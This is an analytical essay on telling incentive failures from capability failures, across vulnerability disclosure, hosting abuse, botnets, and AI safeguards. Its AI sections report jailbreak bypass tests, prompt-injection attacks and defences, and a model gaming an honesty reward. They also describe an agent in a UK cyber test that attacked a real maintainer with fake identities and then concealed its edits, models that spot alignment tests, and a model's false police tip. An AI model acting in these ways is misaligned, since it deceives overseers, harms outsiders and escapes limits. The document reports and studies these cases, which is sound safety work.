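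The data are harder to interpret than that summary suggests. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) reanalyses the records of flaws from 2001 to 2003 that Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang used in a 2010 study. In the raw figures, publicly disclosed flaws took longer to patch than privately reported ones. The blog attributes this to people tending to report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors fixing those first. After adjusting for severity, year and vendor type, it concludes that privately reported flaws took about 35 percent longer to patch than publicly disclosed ones.

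That conclusion appears to have the sign backwards. The blog uses a Cox model, which estimates how likely a patch is to arrive at each moment if it has not arrived yet, so a positive coefficient means a faster patch. The blog's average effect for private reporting is positive. So is its coefficient for severity, which fits the blog's remark that vendors fix severe flaws first. For a flaw of average severity, the published coefficients imply that private reports got faster patches in 2001 and 2002, and slower ones only in 2003.

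This shows how important it is to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of which kinds of flaw people choose to publicise. It does not refute Arora and colleagues, who did their own analysis, and by the blog's own account its model fits poorly.

Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports a less favourable result. Kenna Security and the Cyentia Institute studied 473 exploited flaws and found that releasing attack code before a patch existed gave attackers a head start without making companies treat the problem as urgent. However, releasing a working attack is more drastic than describing a flaw, and the sample leaves out any flaws that were patched quickly enough to prevent an attack.

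### Facial-analysis products after an audit

An early test of how publicity affects AI companies had a rough comparison group, which the British evaluation lacked. In 2017, researchers audited three companies' facial-analysis products on a photo set called the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark. Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, studied what happened after the audit publicly named the companies. They tested the three companies' 2018 products on the same benchmark, along with products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

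According to Communications of the ACM, the three named companies released new versions with significantly lower error rates on faces other than those of white men. The two newcomers still did much worse, with error rates as high as 31 percent for darker-skinned women. General progress in the technology should have been available to all five companies, so it does not easily explain the gap.

According to the same account, the study does not prove that the first audit caused the improvement. The study covered only five companies, and the three may already have been working on the problem. They also knew which benchmark the auditors had used, so their scores on it may have improved more than their products did. Still, the retest showed that lower error rates were achievable in 2018, and Amazon almost certainly had the engineers to achieve them. These error rates are old and don't show how accurate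 today's products are.

### Grok's images of real people

The Grok scandal is a more recent and much less clear-cut test. People had complained about the "undressing" requests since at least June 2025, but xAI took little visible action until 8 January 2026, when X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. Later that month, X announced that it would block Grok from making explicit images of real people.

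xAI's incentive to restrict the feature grew between the surge of requests in late December and the limit on 8 January, as journalists counted the images and regulators took an interest. No breakthrough in image filtering is known from that period. The limit also came only two days after X's head of product had announced record engagement, so the company was giving up something it valued. The speed of the change is strong evidence that xAI could have restricted the feature in the summer of 2025.

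The limit did not make the model better at refusing, so it doesn't show whether xAI could have built a good filter. Some of the later drop in images may also have come from users losing interest, as they often do with internet crazes.

The harm also continued in Grok's own app and on its website, so a count of images posted on X would leave out part of it.

The difference between X and the app is informative because one company controlled both. If xAI had found a reliable way to refuse such requests on X, it could presumably have used it in the app too, and leaving it out would point to an incentive failure. If xAI had only switched off a feature on X, the app shows what Grok still did without a repair. To tell which, an outsider would need to send the same requests to both, including harmless edits of clothed people, which would still work on X if xAI had added a filter but not if it had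 withdrawn the feature.

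## Comparing companies that face the same problem

Grok on X and Grok in its own app are products of one company, but an observer more often has to compare two companies, using one as a yardstick for the other. If one company keeps a harm low at a cost it can bear, the other's best excuse is that its own problem is harder, which is sometimes true.

### What has to match

In 2013 the security company McAfee ranked the Netherlands third in the world for hosting the servers that criminals use to control infected computers. The Dutch press called the country a paradise for cybercriminals, and the matter reached parliament. The Dutch hosting companies' association answered that the country simply had a lot of hosting.

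Tajalizadehkhoob, Böhme and colleagues tested that kind of answer in *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* (2017). They counted phishing sites, which imitate a bank or other company to steal passwords, at 45,358 hosting providers in 2015. Four facts about a provider's size and type of business explained 84 percent of the variation in these counts. They concluded that security effort has only a minor effect on the number of phishing sites.

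Raw counts are a poor way to judge companies, but a company's effort can still matter a lot to each customer. Suppose one provider hosts 100 websites and another hosts a million. Even if carelessness made the small provider's sites ten times as likely to be used for phishing, the large one would have 1,000 times as many phishing sites. Size can therefore explain nearly all the variation in counts even when carelessness greatly increases the risk to each customer.

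Dividing by size helps when comparing providers, but it can mislead. When the researchers considered only the number of internet addresses a provider held, providers with ten times as many addresses tended to have only 3.3 times as many phishing sites. Dividing phishing sites by addresses would therefore make large providers look more careful than they were.

The companies also need to have similar users. *Herding Vulnerable Cats* (Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues, 2017) points out that customers' own security practices limit what a hosting provider can prevent. The provider's control also depends on the technology. For example, a provider keeps more control over a server's settings when customers share the server.

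To get closer matches, the phishing study picked 105 pairs of "statistical twins", providers of similar size and business type, and collected more data on them. Providers had more phishing sites if they hosted more popular websites or more sites built with WordPress, a common publishing program. They had fewer if they charged more, and an extra $50 a year was associated with roughly 30 percent fewer phishing sites. Together with differences between countries, these factors explained 77 percent of the remaining variation, although missing data cut the fullest analysis to 82 providers.

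But a provider partly controls some of these factors. It sets its own prices, and it can help customers keep WordPress up to date. Higher prices may pay for better security, or careless customers may prefer cheap hosts. Adjusting for every difference between two companies may therefore hide some of the effort that the comparison was meant to find.

Attackers are harder to match across companies because they respond to the defences. Criminals may concentrate on a company with slightly weaker defences and make it look far worse than the others, as with advertising networks. Finally, the observer has to measure harm the same way at each company, which was a serious difficulty in the study of internet providers.

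### Internet providers and infected computers

A *botnet* is a network of infected computers that a criminal controls remotely, usually without their owners' knowledge. In *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues (2010) asked whether providers could do more about botnets. A provider can warn a customer or disconnect an infected machine, but much of the harm falls on others.

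The researchers used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody had published or used for real mail. Between 2005 and 2008 it received 63 billion spam messages from about 138 million internet addresses. Botnets sent 80 to 90 percent of spam at the time, so an internet address that sent spam probably belonged to an infected computer. The researchers matched the sending addresses to 200 providers in 40 countries.

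Infections were concentrated among a few providers. The ten with the most spam-sending addresses accounted for around 30 percent of the world total, and the top 50 for over half. A government that wanted providers to act would therefore not need to pursue thousands of small firms. But the largest providers had many infected customers because they had many customers, and they had slightly fewer infections per customer than small providers did.

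Providers of similar size typically differed about a hundredfold in the number of infected machines. Even within the United States or Germany, the gap was at least tenfold. Because providers in one country face the same laws and broadly similar customers, van Eeten and colleagues concluded that providers had considerable freedom to decide how much to do about infections.

Bad luck is an unlikely explanation, because 28 providers were among the 50 worst per customer in all four years. Internet Governance Project's *New OECD study on role of ISPs in fighting infected machines* (2010), a summary of a later version of the study, also notes that providers' performance stayed quite stable while attacks changed rapidly. However, a provider may keep careless customers for years, so stable performance could reflect their behavior rather than the provider's effort. The researchers had only country-level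 data on education and software piracy, which cannot explain differences between providers in the same country.

The measurements were also imperfect because several computers can share one address, and one computer can use several in turn. Some providers blocked the channel that infected machines used to send spam, which could hide infections without removing them. Van Eeten and colleagues found the same patterns when they used spam volume or daily counts instead, but they could not fully correct for blocking.

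The cost of prevention is less clear. Providers that earned less per customer did no worse, which suggests that lack of money was not the main obstacle, though revenue figures covered only about a quarter of the observations. In an earlier study, one provider with over four million customers reported contacting about 1,000 of them a month about infections. It would have had 40,000 infected customers at an infection rate of 1 percent, and 200,000 at the 5 percent that researchers commonly estimated. It could almost certainly have contacted more, but the researchers did not claim that contacting every infected customer would be worth the money.

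The study is good evidence that many of the worse providers could have done better, but much weaker evidence that differences in effort explain the whole hundredfold gap.

### How long criminal websites stayed online

*The Impact of Incentives on Notice and Take-down* (Moore and Clayton, 2008) compares several kinds of criminal website. Removing a site takes similar work whatever it contains, because someone has to find it and persuade the hosting company, the administrator of the machine it runs on or the seller of its domain name to act. The sites differed in who had a reason to request their removal.

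| Type of website | Who sought its removal | Mean lifetime (hours) | Median lifetime (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing on free web space | The company imitated | 4.3 | 0 |
| Phishing on hijacked machines | The company imitated | 3.5 | 0 |
| Phishing by the "rock-phish" gang | The banks imitated | 70.3 | 33 |
| Phishing on "fast-flux" networks | The banks imitated | 96.1 | 25.5 |
| Fake escrow agents | Volunteers | 222.2 | 24.5 |
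| Recruitment of "money mules" | Mostly volunteers | 308.2 | 188 |
| Child sexual abuse images | Hotlines and police | 719 | 288 |
| Pharmacies on fast-flux networks | Apparently nobody | 1,370.7 | 1,404.5 |

(A median of zero means that most of the sites had gone before the researchers could check them. An escrow agent holds a buyer's money until the goods arrive, and a money mule passes on stolen money for a fee.)

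The best-matched comparison is between phishing sites and illegal pharmacies on fast-flux networks, which spread a website over a changing set of hijacked machines. The technical obstacle was the same for both, yet the pharmacies lasted 14 times as long. Banks lose money and customers' trust to phishing, while the pharmacies harmed no company that was trying to remove them.

Criminals set up seven mule-recruitment sites in the name of the real Draper Investment Company, and all seven disappeared at the same time, none more than 62 hours old. The criminals then reused the design for an invented company, Cronos, and those 12 sites lasted 214 hours on average. Draper seems to have acted to protect its name, which an invented company could not do.

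Banks left the mule sites to volunteers, even though phishing gangs need mules to move the money they steal. Each bank would have paid the full cost of removing a site but shared the benefit with its competitors. The banks were very good at removing other websites quickly, which is a nearly identical task, so this looks like an incentive failure.

A company's response time also depends on when it learned of the problem, which complicates the comparison. The figures for phishing on free web space and hijacked machines cover two brands of one company, and only sites that the company knew about. On free web space, the sites it had missed lasted 114.7 hours on average, about 27 times as long as those it knew of, although it had the same interest in removing both. A company can choose how hard to look, but an observer should check when it learned of the problem before treating a slow response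 as unwillingness.

How a hosting company responds to an abuse report depends on its own interests as well as the complainant's. Bijmans, van Eeten and van Wegberg (2026), in *Tickets to Hide*, studied records that Dutch investigators had seized from a hosting company with a reputation for tolerating abuse. Over nine years it received 1.3 million abuse reports and sent its clients just over 9,000 notifications. Many reports may have concerned the same problem, so the response rate could be higher than these totals suggest. The company tended to act on reports about spam and child sexual abuse material, and to neglect those about copyright. It also paid more attention to complainants who could threaten its business, such as the police or blocklist operators. The staff and systems were the same in every case, and passing on a report is easy, so inability does not explain much of the difference.

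### AI developers' safeguards

AI developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch harmful answers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes how the institute's experts tried to get past these safeguards. With one leading system, an expert needed 10 minutes to find a way of reliably getting answers about biological misuse. Another system took more than 7 hours. The two systems were released six months apart.

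Safeguards may have improved during those six months, so effort may not explain the whole gap. But the institute also found large differences among very recent models tested on the same kind of request. It attributes these differences mostly to how much effort and money each company put into its defences and which models it chose to protect most strongly.

The institute also found that differences in capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. General ability is therefore a poor excuse for weak safeguards, but the finding does not prove that effort was the cause. The institute does not publish what each company spent, and it did not design the report to compare named developers. But it has worked with the companies on their safeguards, so its judgement about effort deserves more weight than a guess from test scores.

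Release decisions explain another part of the gap. Some developers publish their model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can then alter the model, and the developer cannot fix the published copies. The experts got past these models' safeguards about as quickly as they got past those of the least protected closed systems. A developer may truthfully say that it knows of no lasting safeguard for such a model, but it chose to publish the weights.

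Some kinds of misuse are also harder to block than others. Even within a single model, safeguards were often much weaker outside biology. Companies have concentrated on biological misuse, but the institute also notes that a dangerous subject with few harmless uses is easier to block without annoying honest users. A comparison between companies therefore has to use the same kind of request for every model.

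FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, published such a comparison in July 2026 and named the companies. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) tests four models under identical conditions and reports what it would cost an attacker to get reliable help from each with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be bypassed for under $300.

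Google almost certainly had the engineers and money to match its rivals, so the result is strong evidence that it could have protected Gemini better, and probably also that xAI could have protected Grok better. It is weaker evidence of an incentive failure, because FAR.AI measured how hard it was to get past the safeguards, not the harm that would follow. If a model can't help an attacker much, its developer may reasonably save its best safeguards for a more capable model.

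Safeguards can also block harmless requests, which a test made up only of attacks will not measure. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful. One model refuses 99 of them and 20 percent of the harmless requests. Another refuses 90 of them and 1 percent of the harmless ones. The stricter model stops nine more harmful requests but also refuses about 190,000 more harmless ones. That might be worthwhile if the nine concerned biological weapons, but surely not if they concerned mild insults.

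Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, which makes it harder for a company to look safe by refusing everything. The index combines four public tests with one that checks whether models still refuse under common attacks. But a combined score also depends on how much weight it gives to each kind of mistake, so an observer still needs the separate results.

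### When every company is lax

In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the American government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), each chatbot produced a feasible plan for a physical attack in under 12 hours. Either a capability failure or an incentive failure could explain the result.

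FAR.AI's test found large differences between the same four companies, but it covered other subjects and took place later. The auditors also gave each chatbot only one of two scenarios and published the results without identifying which chatbot produced each one. The auditors' test shows that all four had a weakness, but it is weak evidence of which company could have done better.

When every company in an industry is lax, as with Developer A and its twins, observers may mistake that laxity for a technical limit. The best company's record shows only the minimum that is possible. Even the internet providers with the fewest infections may have been able to prevent many more.

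FAR.AI's proposed minimum standard for safeguards has the same limitation. It consists entirely of defences that some developers already use, so a company cannot easily call any of them impossible. But if all the developers have neglected a defence, the standard will leave it out too. (An American appeals court recognised the general problem in 1932, when it held in the *T.J. Hooper* case that a whole industry may lag behind in adopting a precaution.)

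One way to identify a lax industry is to compare it with another that does similar work under more pressure. In Moore and Clayton's data, websites with child sexual abuse images stayed up for 30 days on average, although such images are illegal almost everywhere. Banks got phishing sites removed across borders in hours or days, almost always without help from the police or a court. An observer who compared only the hotlines that handle reports of abuse images might have concluded that removing a site in another country takes weeks.

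The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, expected sites in Britain to disappear within 48 hours because it contacted their hosting companies directly. It reported foreign sites to the authorities or a hotline in the host country, and told Moore and Clayton that it was not authorised to send removal notices abroad. The hotline may have been unable to act faster under its rules, but the delay in removing foreign sites came from how governments and hotlines had divided the work, not from any technical limit.

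The comparison is imperfect because police may want to collect evidence before a site disappears, and the researchers did not know how criminals hosted the abuse images. But even phishing sites on fast-flux networks, which are hard to take down, were removed more than seven times as fast as the abuse images, so a difficult hosting method would not explain the whole delay.

An observer can also look for an *independent prototype*, a working version of a precaution built by someone outside the industry. For advertising networks, MadTracer was such a prototype, and it caught malicious advertisements that the networks had let through. A prototype is most persuasive if it existed before the harm, worked on realistic cases and made few mistakes on harmless ones. It should also have been tested against attackers who knew about it, since a new defence may look strong only because nobody has tried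 to get round it. The lack of a prototype proves little in AI, where few outsiders have the data and computing power to build one.

One possible safeguard for open-weight models, still at the prototype stage, is to remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. The UK AI Security Institute reports early evidence that this can prevent some harmful abilities while preserving useful ones, but says it is still unclear how precise or effective the method can be in practice. This evidence is too limited to show that any particular developer could have prevented a harm, but it gives developers a reason to test the method on their own models before they claim that no safeguard can survive the release of a model's weights.

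## AI failures with no known complete fix

The best evidence for a developer's claim that nobody knows how to prevent a failure is that people with strong incentives to prevent it have tried and could not. If the failure damages the developer's own business, the developer bears a large share of the loss, so a lack of incentive cannot explain much. Outside researchers also have a strong incentive, whatever the developer prefers, because whoever publishes the first working fix will become well known for it. If both groups have had money, skill and several years to work on the failure and it persists, the developer probably could not have eliminated it.

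When a failure has no known complete fix, the developer may still have neglected partial fixes that would have prevented most of the harm.

### Prompt injection

An AI *agent* is a language model with tools that let it send email, run programs or fill in forms on websites. Agents read a lot of text that strangers wrote. In *prompt injection*, some of that text contains an instruction, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. For example, an agent asked to summarise a user's inbox might obey a command that a stranger put in one of the emails.

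A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any outside material, such as a stranger's email, as one long sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, but nothing forces the model to treat the parts differently. It learns to do so from examples in training, so it usually does, but not always.

Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Programmers largely solved it by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Nobody knows how to do the same inside a language model without losing much of what makes it useful. The agent has to understand an email to summarise it, and users often want it to follow instructions it reads, such as a website's guide to installing a program. Whether the agent should obey a sentence depends on who wrote it and what the user wants, and the model has to judge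 both from the text.

In December 2025, the British government's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that prompt injection may never be completely preventable, and advised against using a language model at all where the remaining risk is intolerable. OpenAI wrote that month that prompt injection was unlikely ever to be fully solved, much like scams aimed at people. Anthropic had reported in November that its test attacker still succeeded about 1 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser, and that this was a meaningful risk. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced an optional "Lockdown Mode" for users at high risk, which restricts what ChatGPT can do on the web and with other services. This limits the damage from an injection but doesn't make the model better at recognising one.

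OpenAI and Anthropic sell agents, so they would probably call the problem very hard whether or not it was. The Centre sells no agents, so its opinion deserves more weight. The companies' actions are also better evidence than their statements. They use agents on their own code and systems, where they would bear most of the loss from an attack, so a company with a complete fix for prompt injection would surely have used it there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in the spring, partly because its use of agents had outgrown its controls.

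*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks. Most had originally been reported to stop almost every attack. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted its attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences more than 90 percent of the time.

The lack of a complete fix looks like a capability failure. But the harm from prompt injection also depends on what the agent is allowed to do, and developers and users have long known how to limit that. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues had one model plan the steps from the user's request alone, while a second model with no tools read the untrusted text. Their system completed 77 percent of the tasks in a standard test while guaranteeing protection against certain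 attacks, compared with 84 percent for an unprotected agent. The second model could still write a misleading summary, so the fix is incomplete, but seven percentage points seems a small loss for most uses.

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied agents with very few limits. The agents had email accounts, could run any command on their own virtual machines and could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break them. The agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information and could be fooled by someone impersonating an owner. One disabled its whole email client to protect a secret, without properly checking that the secret was gone. The agents also resisted some attacks, including one attempt at prompt injection. The study was not designed to measure how often agents fail. Many of its worst outcomes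 required permissions that an owner could have withheld. Shapira and colleagues point out that the same setup lets an owner grant an agent read-only access to a calendar, for instance.

### False answers stated with confidence

Language models also give false answers, known as "hallucinations", in the same confident tone as true ones. Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang, most of whom worked at OpenAI, argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that hallucinations persist largely because of how developers train and score models. Developers and users often treat them instead as another limit of the technology.

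The argument has two stages. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. It can't infer arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, from patterns in that text. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the collection appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong after this stage. These errors are statistical and don't depend on anyone's incentives.

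But a model could say "I don't know". Later training could teach it to, and Kalai and colleagues blame the scoring for its failure to learn. Most popular tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A model that is 10 percent sure therefore gains a tenth of a point, on average, by guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold t, and taking off t/(1 − t) points for each mistake. If p is the chance that the answer is right, guessing now pays only when

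p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0,

which simplifies to p > t.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a 10 percent chance of guessing each of the rest correctly. Under ordinary scoring, it gets 60 if it admits ignorance on the rest and about 64 if it guesses. If each wrong answer instead loses three points (t = 0.75), guessing brings its score to about 60 + 4 − 108 = −44, while admitting ignorance still earns 60.

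OpenAI's figures for two of its own models support part of this account. On a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered almost every question, getting 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52 percent, and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong. It made about a third as many errors, and its accuracy was only two points lower. The models differed in other ways, so scoring may not explain the whole gap, but the result shows that a developer could greatly reduce false answers in 2025 without teaching the model more facts.

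Changing the reward may not produce the behaviour the developer wants. In February 2026, Anthropic found that a model in training was gaming a reward for honesty by adding many disclaimers and caveats. Such a model would seem more modest without being more informative. A penalty for mistakes also does not prevent false answers that the model is highly confident in, for example because its training data repeated the same error many times.

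The word "incentive" means two things here. Kalai and colleagues describe an incentive that acts on the model during training. An incentive failure also requires that the *company* could have chosen a better reward and did not, because doing so would have cost it something. That is plausible. A company whose model admits ignorance may fall in the rankings, and Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argued in The Conversation that users would abandon a chatbot that declined to answer 30 percent of their questions. Outsiders run many of the rankings, and no company can change them alone. But each company controls its own training, so the rankings explain its choice without making a different one impossible. (One might also expect researchers at OpenAI to notice the faults of public tests more readily than those of OpenAI's business.)

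By this argument, only some false answers are incentive failures. An outside observer can roughly tell which ones by asking the same question several times. Kalai and colleagues asked one model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Changing answers suggest guessing, which better scoring might prevent. If the model repeats the same false date every time, the error is more likely a capability failure.

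### The British test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well seven models could hack into simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents went beyond their task in 10 of 122 runs and took 19 actions aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created several false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. One agent left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used its accounts.

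The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. It took these actions to solve the challenge.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether the model had mistaken the maintainer for part of the simulation. They replayed the incident offline and added evidence to the model's summary of its earlier work that the maintainer was real. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But it kept attacking in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

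Those three samples are good evidence that Anthropic's training had not made the model reliably obey a limit. The other 22 suggest that a plain instruction would have helped. AISI had given no instruction against deceiving people or using the internet to attack them, because one had not seemed necessary with earlier models.

Järviniemi and colleagues then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32 percent, and four other models in between 0.3 and 8 percent. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did. Mythos 5 does badly in this comparison, but two of the other models' rates are hard to interpret. GPT-5.5's written reasoning for holding back mostly involved practical obstacles, so its rate of zero may reflect a lack of skill. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tools' results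 were fabricated in 89 percent of runs.

Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, attempted delivery in only 0.3 percent of runs. But the newer Anthropic models reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, and Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the models behaved better or only recognised the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of runs, down from roughly 80 percent for Mythos 5. The two sets of simulations counted different things, but both suggest improvement, and the 30 percent rate shows that the problem is not completely fixed.

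Anthropic had a strong interest in preventing this behaviour, and had tried to. It believes models learn to take harmful shortcuts partly from faulty training tasks, where cheating works or is the only way to pass. In February it threw away three days of training on an earlier Mythos model after finding signs of cheating. In April it froze all changes to its training tasks for about a month, and flagged over 10 percent of the tasks as faulty. Since Anthropic accepted these delays and still failed to prevent the behaviour, it probably lacks a complete method for doing so.

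Anthropic reports that by the spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, and that human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed warnings from its automated monitors. In documents about earlier models, it had already described both problems it saw in the July incidents, biased reasoning and recklessness in pursuit of a narrow goal. To see what faulty tasks can do, it trained a model on 80 of them. In simulations, that model attacked outside systems and tampered with its own reward. Anthropic's ordinary models did not behave as badly, so checking the tasks appears to work, at least partly, and Anthropic could have done more checking by training more slowly. Nobody outside the company can say how much that would have reduced the July attacks, and Anthropic says only that the faults may have contributed.

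The testers' choices are much easier to judge, because the alternatives were ordinary security measures.

| AISI's choice | Reason for it | Available alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | Realism, and to let the agent download tools | Access only to approved sites |
| Developers' filters against hacking switched off | To measure the model's full ability | Leave the filters off, but restrict the network |
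| No monitor built to watch the test as it ran | Earlier models had seemed low-risk | A monitor that blocks actions outside the task |

Switching off the filters was reasonable, since a test with filters measures the filters as well as the model. The mistake was combining an unfiltered model with open internet access, and AISI concedes that it did not revisit the risk quickly enough as models improved. AISI says it already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations, so it knew how to build them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open access was then standard in AISI's cyber tests but no longer is. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

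This case is unusual because AISI is a public body with no product to sell. Still, the test put the maintainer at risk without directly benefiting them. AISI's lapse may have been an oversight, but oversights are more likely when the people at risk are strangers.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026, a smaller Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website falsely indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police.

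Anthropic disclosed this in October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, along with other cases on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In one, a model submitted forms to a government site when it should have stopped before submitting them. Anthropic described most of the cases as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it cannot complete a task as given. Anthropic said it was changing its training to make this behavior less likely, which implies that it could not yet rule the behavior out.

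Persistence does not obviously explain the false tip. The model had to make up a task for the page it was viewing, which had a form for tips. A better model might have predicted that false information could waste detectives' time and hurt a grieving family. But Anthropic could have prevented the harm without a better model, by using saved copies of web pages or blocking the model from submitting forms. Both are old techniques, though they would have made the exercise less realistic. After the incidents, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which shows that it could do without such access for a while.

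Detection was also slow. According to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the tip. AISI had caught its incident within four days, partly by luck, because the agent used an anonymity network that set off a security alarm. Submitting an ordinary web form sets off no such alarm. But Anthropic had a record of its model's actions, and it had admitted in August that it generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, after the fact.

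Anthropic could review far more transcripts when it had a reason to. It had Claude examine 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged, looking for other cases like four earlier incidents in its cybersecurity tests. Anthropic therefore probably found the false tip late because it gave such cases low priority. The tip did little damage, and a company that searches for the most severe cases first will find cases like this one late. That order may be sensible, but the police, who had no say in it, called the delay "unacceptable", according to The Business Times.

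### Release without a complete fix

If nobody knows how to stop prompt injection, it is unfair to blame a developer for failing to stop it. But the developer still chose to offer an agent and chose what it could do. Those choices depend on the product's benefits, its risks and the limits the developer could place on its use.

Suppose a company has an agent that handles email, and can release it in three versions. The company keeps a fifth of the total benefit as profit and bears 5 percent of the harm. (All the figures are invented and in millions of dollars.)

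| Version | Total benefit | Expected harm | Net benefit to society | Company's own gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts freely | 50 | 40 | 10 | 8 |
| Asks the user before sending anything | 40 | 10 | 30 | 7.5 |
| Only reads and summarises | 20 | 1 | 19 | 3.95 |
| Not released | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of the versions fixes prompt injection. The company releases the one that acts freely, and can truthfully say that no fix exists and that society is better off with the product than without it. But society would gain three times as much from the version that asks first. The company would switch to that version if its share of the loss rose above about 7 percent. If it bore the whole loss, it would choose the version that only reads, which is too cautious. This complicates any rule that makes a developer liable for how much of a risky activity it undertakes.

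Developers release different versions of similar models. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 by invitation only, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters it builds into the generally available Fable 5. This makes sense if the invited organisations need the extra ability and can contain the model. Containment may be difficult, though, since AISI specialises in testing dangerous models and its containment was still inadequate.

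OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests before the model's public release in which it took unsanctioned actions more often than OpenAI's earlier models did. AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such actions, so the tests show that the public product's safety depended heavily on those filters, but not that the product was too dangerous to release. To judge the release, an observer would want to know how often the filters fail during long tasks and what OpenAI would have lost by restricting the model's access to tools.

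The judgement also has to be made again for each new model. Open internet access was a tolerable risk in AISI's tests when agents were less skilled, and METR's view of Anthropic's models rested mainly on what those models could not yet do. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. A developer that cannot trust its tests has a stronger reason to start with narrow permissions and widen them only after watching how the agent uses them.

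## Chatbots and vulnerable users

A chatbot can do harm without tools or permissions if people treat it as a friend or adviser. Since 2024, families and governments have sued OpenAI and Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, celebrities and companions, alleging that the companies' chatbots encouraged suicide, delusions and violence. According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury as of 25 October 2026, so nearly everything said about the individual victims is still an allegation.

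### Whether the chatbot caused the harm

A death can be a capability failure or an incentive failure by a chatbot's developer only if the chatbot contributed to it or the developer had a chance to intervene. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) predicts that OpenAI will dispute that ChatGPT contributed, arguing that the people harmed were in crisis long before they opened it.

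ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The worldwide suicide rate is roughly nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 45,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone, so a list of users who died cannot show whether ChatGPT contributed to their deaths. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 2 percent, about 900 more people would die each year, an increase too small to detect in national statistics.

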